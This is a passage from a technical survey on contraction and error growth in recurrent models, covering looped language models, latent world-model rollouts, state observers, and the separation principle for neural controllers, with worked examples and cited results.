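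Movahedi and colleagues compared FPRM with the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a looped model of the same size with two nested loops. In the last two tasks, the models track rearrangements of five objects, either only even rearrangements (A₅) or all of them (S₅). Training sequences for these tasks have length 32, and test sequences have length 128.

| Task | FPRM | TRM |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme | 94.2% | 74.7% |
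| Maze-Hard | 87.0% | 85.3% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) | 47.5% | 44.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder visual puzzles) | 6.2% | 7.8% |
| A₅ | 98.1% | 45.8% |
| S₅ | 98.8% | 39.4% |

Adding a short convolution along the sequence raised TRM's scores to 91.4% on A₅ and 97.2% on S₅, so most of the difference on these two tasks is unrelated to fixed points. FPRM used more loops on longer sequences and harder puzzles, as intended. But settling to a fixed point doesn't fully explain its accuracy, because a version with the normalisation placed differently had similar residuals on Sudoku but stopped improving after about half as much computation.

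FPRM rereads the whole sequence at every loop, so contraction would erase only the starting value of the latent state. The results on A₅ and S₅ are therefore consistent with the rule that a contracting model can't track states for long. That rule applies to recurrence along the sequence, where the state is the only record of earlier instructions.

A small residual also doesn't show that the answer is right. *A Tilted Bowl Is Not a Slippery Slope* describes a compressed equilibrium model that no longer worked even though its residual was 481 times smaller than the full-precision version's.

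### Extra loops and noise in language models

Looped language models often settle in practice. In a model with about 135 million parameters, *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) found that the median token settled by loop six, while about 10% were still changing at loop eight. Stopping each token once its output was stable matched the quality of eight loops while using an average of 4.94. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) likewise found that tokens settle at different depths in Huginn, a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters. These results show convergence on particular texts but don't prove contraction.

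Keeping the state at a constant size isn't enough to make extra loops useful. The Ouro language models, which were trained with four loops, normalise the state after every loop. Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Rather Than Normalisation Keeps Depth Reusable in Looped Language Models*, removed this step from every loop but the last in the released models. On true-or-false questions about logic circuits, the 2.6-billion-parameter model's accuracy after four loops fell from 64% to zero, because the model no longer gave either permitted answer. Yet the state never grew beyond about twice its length after one loop.

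Viakhirev and colleagues then trained small models from scratch, with 16 random seeds for each design. After the four loops used in training, accuracy was 99.9% without the normalisation and 96.3% with it. After 32 loops, accuracy fell to 93.2% without it and 58.4% with it. The state grew almost fivefold in the models without the normalisation. One explanation they offer is that each loop changes a larger state by a smaller proportion, so the loop settles, but they didn't measure this. They conclude that the output layers have to match the loop they were trained with. When small models trained with the normalisation were run without it, retraining the output layer recovered about a third of the lost accuracy. Retraining the last layer of the block as well recovered all of it.

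Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, added noise to eight models at the start of the loop. Ouro and LoopUS, which receive the prompt only once, produced broken or unrelated text when the noise was four times as large as the state. Huginn, Parcae and Rec-OLMo receive the prompt again at every loop, and noise fifty times as large as the state barely affected them. In these three models, 98% to 100% of tokens also settled, although to count as settled, a token's last steps only had to be less than a quarter the size of its first.

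Noise in the starting state tests the two groups differently. In Ouro, the starting state is the only copy of the prompt, so noise destroys information that even a perfectly contracting loop could not restore. The three models that reread the prompt always start from random noise and are trained to reach the same prediction from any such start. The experiment shows that these three recover from a bad starting state, but it doesn't test errors that arise midway through the loops or in the encoded prompt.

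## World models rolled forward without observations

A world model predicts how an environment changes in response to actions. It receives no new observations while an agent is planning, whereas a looped transformer can reread its input at every loop. An encoder first turns the latest observation, such as a camera image, into a latent state. A learned transition then takes this state and a proposed action and returns the next latent state, and the process repeats with the next action. The agent rolls out many candidate action sequences this way, scores the predicted outcomes, and carries out the best sequence or only its first action.

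Training often uses one-step predictions that start from states the encoder computed from real observations. In a rollout, each prediction after the first starts from the previous one, so an error at step 1 passes through all later transitions.

### Two versions of the error bound

Let f be the true transition between latent states and f̂ the learned one, with the same actions in both. After a step, the predicted state is f̂(ĥ) and the true state is f(h). The triangle inequality bounds the distance between them by way of an intermediate point, which can be either f̂(h) or f(ĥ):

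|f̂(ĥ) − f(h)| ≤ |f̂(ĥ) − f̂(h)| + |f̂(h) − f(h)|,

|f̂(ĥ) − f(h)| ≤ |f̂(ĥ) − f(ĥ)| + |f(ĥ) − f(h)|.

The first line is the error recursion from the first section, with the learned transition's Lipschitz constant L and the model's mistake at the true state h. The second line is the same recursion with the true dynamics' constant K and the mistake at the predicted state ĥ. If the mistake is at most ε at every state, both bounds hold, so we can use the smaller of L and K.

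Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved this bound for environments with random outcomes, where the error is a distance between probability distributions. They also showed that the bound is tight for deterministic linear models. With a one-step error of 0.01, the bound after 50 steps is about 11.6 for a Lipschitz constant of 1.1 and about 0.10 for a constant of 0.9.

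This difference also affects planning. Suppose that each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, and that the reward changes by at most 1 per unit of distance between states. Asadi and colleagues show that if γC < 1, where C is the smaller of the two constants, the error in the predicted total reward is at most γε/((1 − γ)(1 − γC)). For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.47 if C = 0.9 and 9 if C = 1.1.

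Such bounds can rank models badly. In *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, Song and Cai (2026) estimated a bound on the growth per step for models whose state is a network of connected nodes. The estimate was 8.7 for a chain and 225 for a fully connected network, but the latter had the lower error after 32 steps.

### A contracting model of a falling pole

Forcing L down to 0.9 guarantees an error below 0.10 only if ε stays at 0.01, which it can't do when the real system is unstable.

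Suppose a pole near upright leans 10% further at each step (h → 1.1h). Two poles start 0.01 radians from upright, on opposite sides. After 25 steps, each leans about 0.11 radians, so they are 0.22 radians apart. A model that shrinks distances by 10% per step places them at most 0.0014 radians apart, so it must be wrong by about 0.11 radians for at least one of them, however it was trained.

The same argument limits the guarantee in general. Suppose two states are a distance D apart and the real system doesn't bring them closer together. The model moves them to within LD of each other, so its errors at the two states add up to at least (1 − L)D, and at least one of these errors is (1 − L)D/2 or more. Therefore ε ≥ (1 − L)D/2, and the ceiling on the accumulated error, ε/(1 − L), is at least D/2 for any L below 1. A ceiling of 0.10 is possible only if the real system brings every pair of states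 more than 0.2 apart closer together. Changing the metric doesn't help with the pole, because an unstable system like this one doesn't contract in any fixed metric.

A contracting model also understates the effects of actions. A push that changes the real pole's lean by 0.01 radians now changes its lean 25 steps later by 0.11 radians, but the model predicts a change of at most 0.0007 radians. A planner using that model would assign little value to correcting a small lean early.

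This conflict arises when the planner compares fixed sequences of actions. If a policy instead chooses each action from the predicted state, the policy becomes part of the recurrence. For example, combining an exact model of the pole, h → 1.1h + u, with the policy u = −0.3h gives h → 0.8h. The combined recurrence is contracting, so errors in the predicted lean h fade, even though the pole model alone would amplify them.

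Models can also contract by accident. In *LeHami*, Yalovetzky, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) trained models on eight-step video clips of five simulated systems: two kinds of pendulum, a mass on a spring, two interacting bodies and a cart balancing a pole. Both a standard feed-forward network and a transformer produced rollouts that contracted relative to the true motion in all five systems. If distances shrink by 1% per step, 92% of a distance remains after eight steps, so the shrinkage hardly affects the training loss, but only about 60% remains after 50 steps.

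The paper's proposed model, LeHami, rules out this kind of shrinkage. It splits the latent state into position-like and momentum-like halves and computes each step from a learned energy function. Each step makes three smaller updates, each changing one half by an amount that depends only on the other half and, in some cases, the action. These updates can bend or stretch a set of states but can't change its volume, so the states can't all merge. Over long horizons, LeHami predicted positions better than both alternatives in four of the five systems and velocities better in three. Over short horizons, the unconstrained models were more accurate in two of the five.

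Yalovetzky and colleagues point out that preserving volume doesn't limit errors. A map that doubles one coordinate and halves another preserves area but doubles every error in the first coordinate. The constraint wasn't decisive for accuracy either, since LeWorldModel (LeWM), an unconstrained model with a richer encoder that reads three frames, was more accurate than LeHami in four of the five systems.

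A fairer test for an unstable system compares how long a forecast stays useful with how quickly the system itself separates nearby states. *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models* (2026) describes the usual measure for chaotic systems. It is the time until the error first exceeds half the system's normal variation, divided by the time tiny errors take to grow by a factor of about 2.7.

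### Training for agreement over 20 steps

A common way to improve rollouts is to train on several steps at once. Bhand and Joshi (2026), in *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry*, studied how this affects expansion. Their model has a GRU transition and learns to reconstruct its input and to predict one step ahead. They added a consistency loss,

w · Σ |ĥₜ₊ₖ − hₜ₊ₖ|², for k = 1, 3, 5, 10, 15 and 20,

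where ĥₜ₊ₖ is the state after k steps of rollout, hₜ₊ₖ is the encoding of the actual observation at that time, and w sets the weight of this loss.

To measure expansion, they drew 240 random pairs of latent states from held-out data and rolled both states in each pair forward 20 steps with the same actions. They divided each pair's final distance by its initial distance and took the 95th percentile of these ratios. A value below 1 means at least 95% of the sampled pairs ended up no further apart than they began.

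| Data | Expansion, w = 0 | Expansion, w = 0.8 | Runs below 1 at w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving-MNIST (videos of moving digits) | 4.96 | 1.01 | 4 of 6 |
| Pendulum with a motor | 2.51 | 1.74 | 0 of 3 |
| Cart balancing a pole | 2.96 | 3.17 | 0 of 5 |
| KTH (real videos of human actions) | 3.32 | 1.41 | 0 of 3 |

On Moving-MNIST, the mean squared error at step 20 also halved, from 0.365 to 0.177. Adding the consistency loss at w = 0.2 was enough to produce nearly all of this improvement, with an expansion of 1.04 and an error of 0.177. The drop in expansion below 1 at w = 0.8 is less clear than it appears in the table, because Bhand and Joshi ran three extra seeds only at that weight and at zero. Across the three seeds they ran at every weight, the average expansion at w = 0.8 is 1.04, the same as at 0.2 and 0.6.

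The measure is a sample statistic, so a value below 1 doesn't certify contraction. Up to 12 of the 240 pairs can separate by any amount, and states outside the sample may behave differently. A ratio over 20 steps also doesn't bound the expansion in each step. Random pairs are also usually far apart, while prediction errors start small. In a bounded chaotic system, two random states are about as far apart as states can get, so their distance may hardly change while tiny errors grow rapidly.

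In briefly trained models without the consistency loss, the 20-step measure was 1.295, but the average stretching of tiny differences in a single step, estimated from the Jacobian, was 1.285. If that stretching continued in the same direction for 20 steps, it would multiply an error by about 150. With the loss, the Jacobian estimate fell to 1.018.

Values near 1 are plausible for Moving-MNIST, since videos of two different digits should neither merge nor separate without limit. An accurate model of the cart and pole should expand the distance between trajectories. The consistency loss reduced that model's 20-step error from about 0.0004 to 0.0001 while the expansion stayed near 3, which is consistent with the model having learned how a pole falls. Confirming this would require the same ratio for the real systems, which Bhand and Joshi don't report.

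They looked for an explanation in the influence of actions, which they imitated by adding noise to the latent states of the digit model during training. With w = 0.8, ten noise levels η between 0 and 1.2, and five seeds at each, the expansion was approximately

1.23 + 1.82η.

They then estimated equivalent noise levels for the pendulum and the cart. At those levels, this line predicts an expansion of 2.2 for the pendulum, well above the measured 1.74, and 3.1 for the cart, close to the measured 3.17.

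In the same experiment, expansion also rose without making the predictions worse. At w = 1.2, raising η from 0 to 1 increased the expansion from 1.05 to 3.06, but the error at step 20 stayed at 0.177. At w = 0.4, the expansion rose from 1.09 to 2.80 and the error again barely changed. Bhand and Joshi had earlier found that the drop in expansion statistically accounted for about 94% of the association between w and the error, but they warned that this didn't establish a cause, and the noise results justify that warning.

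### Low expansion and good planning

Bhand and Joshi also used their frozen pendulum models for planning. At each decision, the planner sampled 32 sequences of ten actions, rolled them out in latent space and chose the best. Over 20 episodes for each of three seeds, the average return was −713 without the consistency loss, −756 at w = 0.8 and −768 at w = 1.2, where higher is better. The models with the most expansion therefore did best on average, but the differences were small compared with the variation between seeds, and the planner was crude. The experiment found no benefit from lower expansion, though it doesn't establish that lower expansion does harm.

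Earlier experiments by Asadi and colleagues, using models of a cart and pole and of a pendulum, gave a more favourable result. Unlike the later experiment, they limited the models' Lipschitz constant directly and trained policies inside the constrained models. According to Bhand and Joshi, returns were highest at an intermediate limit. This is consistent with the argument about the falling pole, because a strict limit stops the model from representing the real motion and a loose one lets errors grow.

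One-step accuracy is also an unreliable guide to planning success. In *Beyond One-Step Accuracy*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) replaced LeWM's transformer transition with an affine recurrence whose matrix depends on the action. A given action sequence therefore multiplies errors by the same matrices, whatever the state. They trained their model, SALT, on five-step rollouts and tested it on four tasks: navigating two rooms, reaching with a jointed arm, pushing a block and moving a cube. SALT's one-step error was 1.48 to 2.19 times LeWM's, but its plans succeeded 92.7% of the time, compared with 82.7% for LeWM.

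Slower error growth may be part of the explanation. On the block-pushing task, the largest possible amplification of an initial error in SALT rose from 2.63 after one step to 11.26 after 20. In LeWM, counting only the effect of its most recent state, it rose from 2.46 to 21.51. Neither model contracts. Slower growth can't explain everything, because the largest improvement came on the cube task, where success rose from 67% to 94% although the two models had similar rollout errors over much of the horizon.

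A planner picks the action sequence with the best predicted outcome, so it tends to favour sequences for which the model's predictions are too optimistic. In 23.3% of LeWM's attempts at the cube task, the plan failed and the predicted cost rose more than fivefold once the model received the actual result. This happened in 2.0% of SALT's attempts. An error averaged over recorded actions can miss such cases, because the planner may choose actions that are rare in the recordings.

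Multi-step training was not beneficial in itself. It raised SALT's average success from 84.4% to 92.7% but lowered LeWM's from 82.7% to 77.8%.

An agent can also perform a task well even when its world model predicts poorly. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) compares reward with how closely rollouts follow the encoded observations and finds that the two measure different aspects of a model. One possible reason is that an agent's policy and value networks compensate for errors in its transition model.

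### Three-second predictions for a quadrotor

*SkyJEPA* (Rao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested latent rollouts on a small four-rotor drone. Its encoders take the last half second of states and motor commands, and a GRU predicts the next latent state. The model has about 9,000 parameters. Training used 20-step rollouts, or one second of flight, and a penalty that kept the encoder from mapping every state to the same point. All the data came from 20,000 simulated flights by 500 versions of the drone, which varied in properties such as mass, drag and motor response.

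After this training, Rao and colleagues froze the latent model and trained a decoder to recover the drone's physical state. The decoder predicts corrections to the acceleration and rotation, then updates velocity, position and orientation using the equations of motion.

One measure of how errors compound is the rollout error at each step divided by the error of the same model when it receives the true past states. At step 60, three times the training horizon, this ratio was about 1.4 for SkyJEPA and 2.4 for a model that predicts the physical state directly. SkyJEPA's error was then growing by about 0.11 per step, compared with 0.23 for the direct model. In the first ten steps, SkyJEPA had the higher ratio, although both errors were small.

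Rao and colleagues attribute the slower growth to latent prediction, but the decoder accounts for most of the gain in accuracy:

| Model | Position error (m) | Orientation error (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction | 8.80 | 53.4 |
| Direct prediction with a physics penalty | 7.12 | 49.1 |
| SkyJEPA with a general decoder | 5.56 | 40.2 |
| Latent model trained by reconstruction, physics decoder | 1.53 | 5.3 |
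| SkyJEPA with the physics decoder | 1.43 | 4.7 |

The comparison doesn't include a direct model that uses the same equations of motion, so it can't show how much latent prediction adds when both models use them.

The physics decoder isn't contracting. If two predictions start with velocities that differ by 0.1 metres per second and receive the same accelerations, their positions are 0.3 metres apart after 60 steps. A real drone would drift in the same way, so a decoder that made the two positions converge would be less accurate.

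Corrupted sensor readings reduced SkyJEPA's advantage. With clean inputs, its median error was about 55% below the direct model's, but the gap was 25% to 30% with moderate noise and 10% at the highest noise level. In outdoor flights, a controller using SkyJEPA followed a circle with an average position error of 0.24 metres, compared with 0.39 metres for one using the direct model. On the fastest path, the errors were 0.45 and 0.61 metres. The controller planned only 15 steps ahead and replanned whenever it had a new state estimate, so these flights didn't depend on accurate three-second predictions.

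### Predicting several steps in one call

Another approach feeds predictions back less often. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) proposed models that map a state and a sequence of actions directly to a later state. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (Song, Wang and Li, 2026) uses a similar idea to train a policy. The policy outputs H actions at once, and one call to the world model returns all H resulting latent states. The agent carries out only the first action before observing the environment again.

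If a system expands differences by a factor of 1.1 per step, a model with a one-step error of 0.01 accumulates an error of up to 0.01 × (1 + 1.1 + 1.21 + 1.331), or 0.046, over four steps. A model that predicts all four steps directly improves on this bound if its error at the fourth step is below 0.046. Improving on the bound becomes harder as the horizon H grows, because the model has to learn the combined effect of more actions.

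Song and colleagues measured both effects. The one-step model's error grew much faster over successive predictions, but the chunk model's error also increased with H. The agent performed best with H = 2 and H = 4 and worse with H = 5. Song and colleagues used H = 3 in their main experiments, which covered 19 simulated tasks for a humanoid robot with 61 control inputs. Their method had the best average performance of those tested. It also trained in about half the time of TD-MPC2, which plans with a one-step latent model, and chose an action in 1.4 milliseconds, compared with 40.8 for TD-MPC2.

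When Song and colleagues kept the policy but replaced the chunk model with a one-step model, the score fell from 954 to 22 for walking and from 629 to 10 for running. Compounding prediction errors are probably not the main reason for such a large drop over three steps. The gradients used to train the policy pass backwards through the rollout and are multiplied by the Jacobian of every model call. Song and colleagues found that these gradients fluctuated strongly in a comparable one-step method. The chunk model avoids the repeated multiplication because it is called only once.

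Their policy kept a real four-legged robot standing on its hind legs for 20 seconds in seven of ten trials, compared with four of ten for a method without a world model. But predicting in chunks doesn't make such a system stable. In the example above, an error in the starting state still grows by a factor of 1.46 over four steps, and an accurate four-step model has to reproduce that growth.

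## Recurrent state estimators inside a control loop

A controller often needs quantities that no sensor measures directly, such as a drone's velocity. An observer is a recurrent system that estimates the state of the plant (the machine or process under control) from the available measurements. Like a world model, it predicts the plant's next state, but it also receives a new measurement at every step, which it can use to correct its estimate.

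### Correcting a prediction with a measurement

Take the falling pole from the previous section, whose lean follows h → 1.1h + u, where u is the controller's push. If an observer only copies this equation, its error grows by 10% at every step. Suppose now that a sensor measures the lean, so that y = h, and the observer adds a multiple G of the gap between measurement and estimate:

ĥ → 1.1ĥ + u + G(y − ĥ).

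Subtracting the pole's equation from the estimator's gives the error update e → (1.1 − G)e. With G = 0.6, the error halves at every step, although the pole is as unstable as before.

The observer is a contracting recurrent model with inputs u and y. The pole's true lean is one of the observer's runs, since the correction vanishes when ĥ = h. Every other run therefore converges to the true lean. The REN described earlier could estimate a system that doesn't contract in the same way.

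A larger G isn't always better when the readings contain independent random noise. With G = 1.1, the initial error disappears in one step, but the estimate's error is then 1.1 times as large as a typical reading's. With G = 0.2, the initial error shrinks by only 10% a step, but the lasting error is 0.46 times as large as a typical reading's.

### From a contracting latent state to an estimate

The pole's observer contains the pole's equation. Andrieu, Bernard and colleagues (2026), in *Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models*, study networks that learn to estimate without one. Their latent state z and estimate x̂ follow

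dz/dt = κg(z, o), x̂ = γ(z),

where o is the measurement, g and the decoder γ are learned, and the gain κ sets how fast the latent state moves. The first condition is that the symmetric part of g's Jacobian J, which is ½(J + Jᵀ), has no eigenvalue above −1. Any two latent runs with the same measurements then approach each other at least as fast as exp(−κt).

If the plant is deterministic, contraction also makes the latent state z converge to a function of the plant's state x. Once the network has been receiving measurements for an infinitely long time, its starting state no longer affects z, so z depends only on past measurements. The present x determines the plant's whole past, including those measurements, so z = T(x) for some function T. Andrieu and colleagues prove that a smooth T exists if κ is more than twice the Lipschitz constant of the plant's dynamics, and that z approaches T(x)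 at the rate κ from any starting point.

The decoder has to invert T, which requires different plant states to produce different latent states. For example, suppose a cart moves at constant velocity v and a sensor measures its position p. Give the network two latent numbers:

dz₁/dt = κ(p − z₁), dz₂/dt = 2κ(p − z₂).

Both z₁ and z₂ follow the position p with a lag. At constant velocity v, z₁ settles at p − v/κ and z₂ at p − v/(2κ), so a decoder can recover v = 2κ(z₂ − z₁) and p = 2z₂ − z₁. If z₁ and z₂ had the same rate, they would become equal and the decoder could not recover the velocity.

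The general theorem has corresponding conditions:

- The measurements and their first ℓ time derivatives determine the plant's state. For the cart, ℓ = 1.
- The latent state has at least ℓ + 1 numbers for each measured quantity.
- Different measurements push the latent state differently, and a rank condition excludes cases like the two equal rates. For one-layer networks with smooth, strictly increasing activations and one measured quantity, Andrieu and colleagues prove that almost all weights satisfy the rank condition at any given measurement.

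If the plant's state also stays in a bounded region and κ is large enough, the error with an exact decoder is at most

cκ^ℓ exp(−κt)|z₀ − T(x₀)|,

with c a constant. The exponential eventually outweighs κ^ℓ, so a large enough gain achieves any accuracy within any given time.

Sensor errors limit how far κ can usefully be raised. In the cart example, the decoder multiplies z₂ − z₁ by 2κ, and a sensor error that never exceeds d can shift the velocity estimate by up to κd. In general, the bound on the lasting error is proportional to κ^ℓ times the largest sensor error. If ℓ = 3, doubling κ raises the bound eightfold. Once the sensor error ends, its effect on the network decays at a rate of at least κ/2.

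A high gain also makes the inverse of T steeper, so the decoder has to be larger. The bound on its number of weights grows roughly like (κ^ℓ/ε)^m, where ε is the precision and m is the number of latent variables. With ℓ = 3 and m = 4, doubling κ multiplies that bound by about 4,000. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist but doesn't guarantee that training finds them.

Andrieu and colleagues tested this trade-off on a simulated oscillator with an unknown constant parameter. The network had to estimate the parameter from measurements of the oscillator's position alone, which continue to provide information about it over time. They trained 144 models with gains κ from 0.5 to 20 and decoders between 32 and 4,096 units wide. Wider decoders reduced the lasting error, and at every width the error fell until κ reached about 2 and then rose again.

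### A contracting GRU on a mobile robot

For a real robot, Andrieu and colleagues designed a GRU-like cell with the update

z → z + δκ(−αz + r·n),

where δ is the time step, r is a gate between 0 and 1, n is a candidate between −1 and 1, and the product is taken unit by unit. They set δ = ⅓ second, κ = 1 and α = 2.5, which gives z → z/6 + r·n/3. Training keeps the spectral norms of both recurrent weight matrices at or below 1.

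Under these limits, the continuous-time condition holds with a largest eigenvalue of at most −1.25. On 26,888 time steps of validation data, the largest eigenvalue measured in the first layer never rose above −2.16. The paper's sufficient condition for discrete steps would require a step below about 0.2 seconds. The actual step is longer, but a direct calculation shows that differences still shrink. The gate's slope is at most ¼ and the candidate's at most 1, so r·n changes by at most 1.25 times the change in z. One layer therefore shrinks differences to at most 1/6 + 1.25/3 = 0.583 of their size per step, and to below 1% within three seconds.

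The robot estimates its position by adding up small movements measured by its wheel and inertial sensors, so measurement errors accumulate as drift. The network predicts a correction to each measured movement. Andrieu and colleagues collected 27 km of driving over 18 hours in four buildings and used lidar-based positions as training targets. They tested the network in a building absent from the training data, where it received only movement readings and speed commands.

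An ordinary GRU and the contracting one, each with two layers of 128 units, greatly improved on the raw estimates. The contracting network was more accurate, and its results varied less over five training runs. In all 20 trials that ran two copies of the ordinary GRU on the same inputs from different starting states, the copies' states also converged. Andrieu and colleagues suggest that contraction emerges in well-trained sequence models. Miller and Hardt's search on language models also supports this, but neither their search nor the 20 trials certify contraction on other inputs.

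The certificate covers the network's latent state but not the robot's position. The position is a running sum, so errors in it persist. A constant error of 1 mm per step would add up to almost 11 metres in an hour of straight driving.

### How two stable parts form an unstable loop

So far the estimator has only observed the plant. Once a controller acts on its estimates, they affect the plant and therefore the measurements used to compute the next estimates.

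Consider a stable plant with a controller that uses an estimate s of its state:

x → 0.9x − 1.5s.

If s equals x exactly, this becomes x → −0.6x, which converges quickly. Now let s come from a sensor that moves 30% of the way to the true state at each step:

s → 0.7s + 0.3x.

This sensor is stable too, and it is exact whenever x stays constant. Yet the combined system has a spectral radius of 1.04, so oscillations grow by about 4% a step. The sensor lags behind the plant, so the controller keeps pushing after the plant has passed its target.

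Small-gain theorems give a sufficient condition for avoiding this. If the factor by which a disturbance grows over a full trip round the loop is below 1, disturbances shrink with each trip and the loop is stable. Here, a lasting change of 1 in s moves the plant's resting state by 1.5/(1 − 0.9) = 15, and the sensor passes that change on in full, so a disturbance can return 15 times as large after one trip.

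The small-gain condition is conservative because it does not account for signs and timing. Here it would require a controller gain below 0.1 instead of 1.5, although the loop is stable up to about 1.23. Gokhale and colleagues add that small-gain results treat each part as a disturbance to the other, so they typically guarantee slower convergence than the parts have on their own.

A better sensor avoids the problem without weakening the controller. The lagging sensor is in fact an observer with G = 0.3 and a wrong model, in which the plant never moves. Giving it the right model and the control signal produces

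s → 0.9s − 1.5s + 0.3(x − s).

The estimation error e = s − x now follows e → 0.6e regardless of the plant's state, so it decays to zero. The plant follows x → −0.6x − 1.5e, so the error still disturbs it, but x also decays to zero as the error shrinks.

### The nonlinear separation principle

For linear systems, engineers can design a stable controller as if the state were known, design a stable observer separately, and connect them, and the combined system is always stable. *Output-Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems using Control Contraction Metrics and Convex Optimization* (2014) points out that this separation principle fails for general nonlinear systems.

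For example, suppose an estimation error e enters a plant as dx/dt = −x + x²e. Without the error, x decays to zero from any starting value. But if x starts at 3 and e = exp(−t), x becomes infinite after 0.55 time units. The error decays exponentially, but x² grows faster than the error shrinks, so the error's effect on x increases.

Gokhale and colleagues prove a separation principle for nonlinear plants in continuous time under four premises:

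1. If the controller knows the exact state, the controlled plant contracts at a rate c_K towards a resting state x*.
2. The controller has a Lipschitz constant ℓ_K, and the plant's rate of change has a Lipschitz constant ℓ_u with respect to the control signal, the same for all states.
3. When the estimate is exact, the observer moves exactly as the plant does.
4. Two runs of the observer with the same control signals and measurements approach each other at a rate c_O.

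The argument has two steps. By premise 3, the plant's true state is a run of the observer, just as the pole's lean was. By premise 4, the estimate x̂ converges to it, and the error is at most exp(−c_O t) times its initial size. The plant then behaves like the ideal controlled plant with an added disturbance, which premise 2 limits to ℓ_uℓ_K times the estimation error. By premise 1, the ideal plant contracts, so it recovers as the disturbance fades:

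|x − x*| ≤ exp(−c_K t)|x₀ − x*| + ℓ_uℓ_K β(t)|x̂₀ − x₀|,

where β(t) = (exp(−c_O t) − exp(−c_K t))/(c_K − c_O) if the two rates differ. The function β starts at zero, rises and then decays. With c_K = 1, it peaks at 0.25 for c_O = 2 and at 0.08 for c_O = 10.

The plant and its estimate thus converge exponentially to x* from any starting point. Unlike general theorems on connected contracting systems, this result allows the plant to be unstable without control. It also doesn't require the loop as a whole to contract. Premise 2 excludes the exploding example, where the effect of an error grows with x².

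Many earlier nonlinear results relied on observers much faster than the plant. These observers can briefly produce very large estimates, which in some cases drive the state to infinity in finite time. The 2014 paper used contraction to avoid this for plants that meet a stronger, "universal" form of stabilizability and detectability. *Controller Design for Structured State-space Models via Contraction Theory* (2026) gives a discrete-time version for state-space models.

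### Plants modelled by recurrent networks

Gokhale and colleagues apply the principle to plants that engineers have modelled with a recurrent network:

dx/dt = −x + Ψ(Wx + Bu), y = Cx,

where Ψ applies an activation function to each unit. The controller is u = Kx̂, and the observer adds its correction G(y − Cx̂) inside the activation function. With exact knowledge of the state, the controlled plant is again a recurrent network, with weights W + BK. The observer is one with weights W − GC. The authors' contraction test therefore applies to both, and a change of variables turns the search for K and for G into two separate LMIs.

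A continuous-time version of the one-bit cell has a single unit, with W = 2 and B = C = 1. Without control, it settles near +0.96 or −0.96, and an uncorrected copy that starts on the opposite side of zero stays there. Setting K = −1.5 and G = 1.5 gives both the controlled plant and the observer a self-weight of 0.5, so both contract at a rate of 0.5 and the cell settles at zero from any starting state.

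In a test, Gokhale and colleagues fitted a network with eight tanh units to a two-tank system and added a slow integral controller, which keeps adjusting the control signal until the output reaches its target. The loop followed a target that changed in steps. Their certificate for the integral part requires the activation's slope to have a positive lower bound. Tanh's slope has such a bound only over a bounded range of inputs, so the global guarantee doesn't fully cover this test.

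### GRUs as virtual sensors

A virtual sensor uses other signals to estimate a quantity that would be expensive to measure. When engineers train a GRU as the sensor, nothing ensures that its dynamics match the plant's, so premise 3 may fail. Hilgert and Schwung (2025), in *Stability Analysis of Soft Sensor-Based Control Systems*, instead test the stability of the whole loop. They combine the plant, the controller and the sensor into one linear system with an activation function on each of several channels. They then use an LMI to search for a Lyapunov function that includes the area under each activation curve.

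This method doesn't apply to standard GRUs because their gates multiply two signals that both depend on the state, and the "area" for such a product generally depends on the path between two states. Loops with GRUs may still be stable. Hilgert and Schwung replace the update gate with a fixed learned fraction and add the reset gate's signal instead of multiplying by it.

On a benchmark for predicting the remaining life of jet engines, capped at 120 time steps, the modified network had an average error of 20.7, compared with 19.4 for a GRU and 21.2 for an LSTM. These figures are averages over the settings tried in a hyperparameter search, so they don't compare the best version of each network. Hilgert and Schwung then certified a loop with a linearised boiler, a controller with output limits and a three-neuron sensor. The LMI grows quadratically with the size of the hidden state, which may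 make larger sensors hard to certify.

A stable loop can still settle at the wrong value. If a virtual temperature sensor reads five degrees too low, an integral controller will hold the process five degrees too hot.

### Wrong models, invisible states and faulty sensors

Gokhale and colleagues show that if the observer and controller use a slightly wrong parameter, the errors stay bounded but no longer vanish. When the parameter is off by Δ, the estimation error that remains is at most a constant times Δ/c_O. This bound requires that the effect of the wrong parameter stay below a single limit across all states. The lagging sensor does not meet this requirement because its model error grows with the state. The plant then affects the estimation error again, and the loop can become unstable.

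If the measurements don't determine the state, a contracting observer may not exist. For example, if a cart's sensor measures only velocity, two carts at different positions can produce identical readings forever, so no observer can tell them apart. For recurrent plants, Gokhale and colleagues prove that their observer test can succeed only if every part of the state that the measurements miss decays by itself when the activation function is removed.

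The controller can also affect what a sensor reveals. If dx₁/dt = u·x₂ and the sensor measures only x₁, the measurements give no information about x₂ while u = 0, and a successful controller may drive u to 0. *Exponential stabilizability and observability at the target imply semiglobal exponential stabilizability* (Andrieu, Brivadis and colleagues, 2024) notes that most nonlinear separation principles rule out this problem by assumption. Its method periodically reshapes the control signal to follow a template that keeps the state observable.

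The observer's correction fails when a sensor fault is permanent. Suppose the pole's controller uses u = −0.3ĥ and its observer uses G = 0.6. If the sensor always reads 0.01 radians too high, the estimate ends up 0.012 radians too high and the pole comes to rest leaning 0.018 radians the other way. If the sensor instead freezes at 0.01, the observer still contracts and its estimate settles at 0.0075, so the controller applies a constant push and the pole falls.

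## Neural controllers certified with learned contraction metrics

The separation principle requires a controller that makes the plant contract, and the LMI in the previous section finds one only for plants modelled by recurrent networks. For other nonlinear plants, some engineers train one neural network as the controller and another as the contraction metric, then try to prove that the controller makes the plant contract under that metric. The learned metric can vary with the state, unlike the metrics used for RENs and in the LMI tests.

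### The inequality that both networks must satisfy

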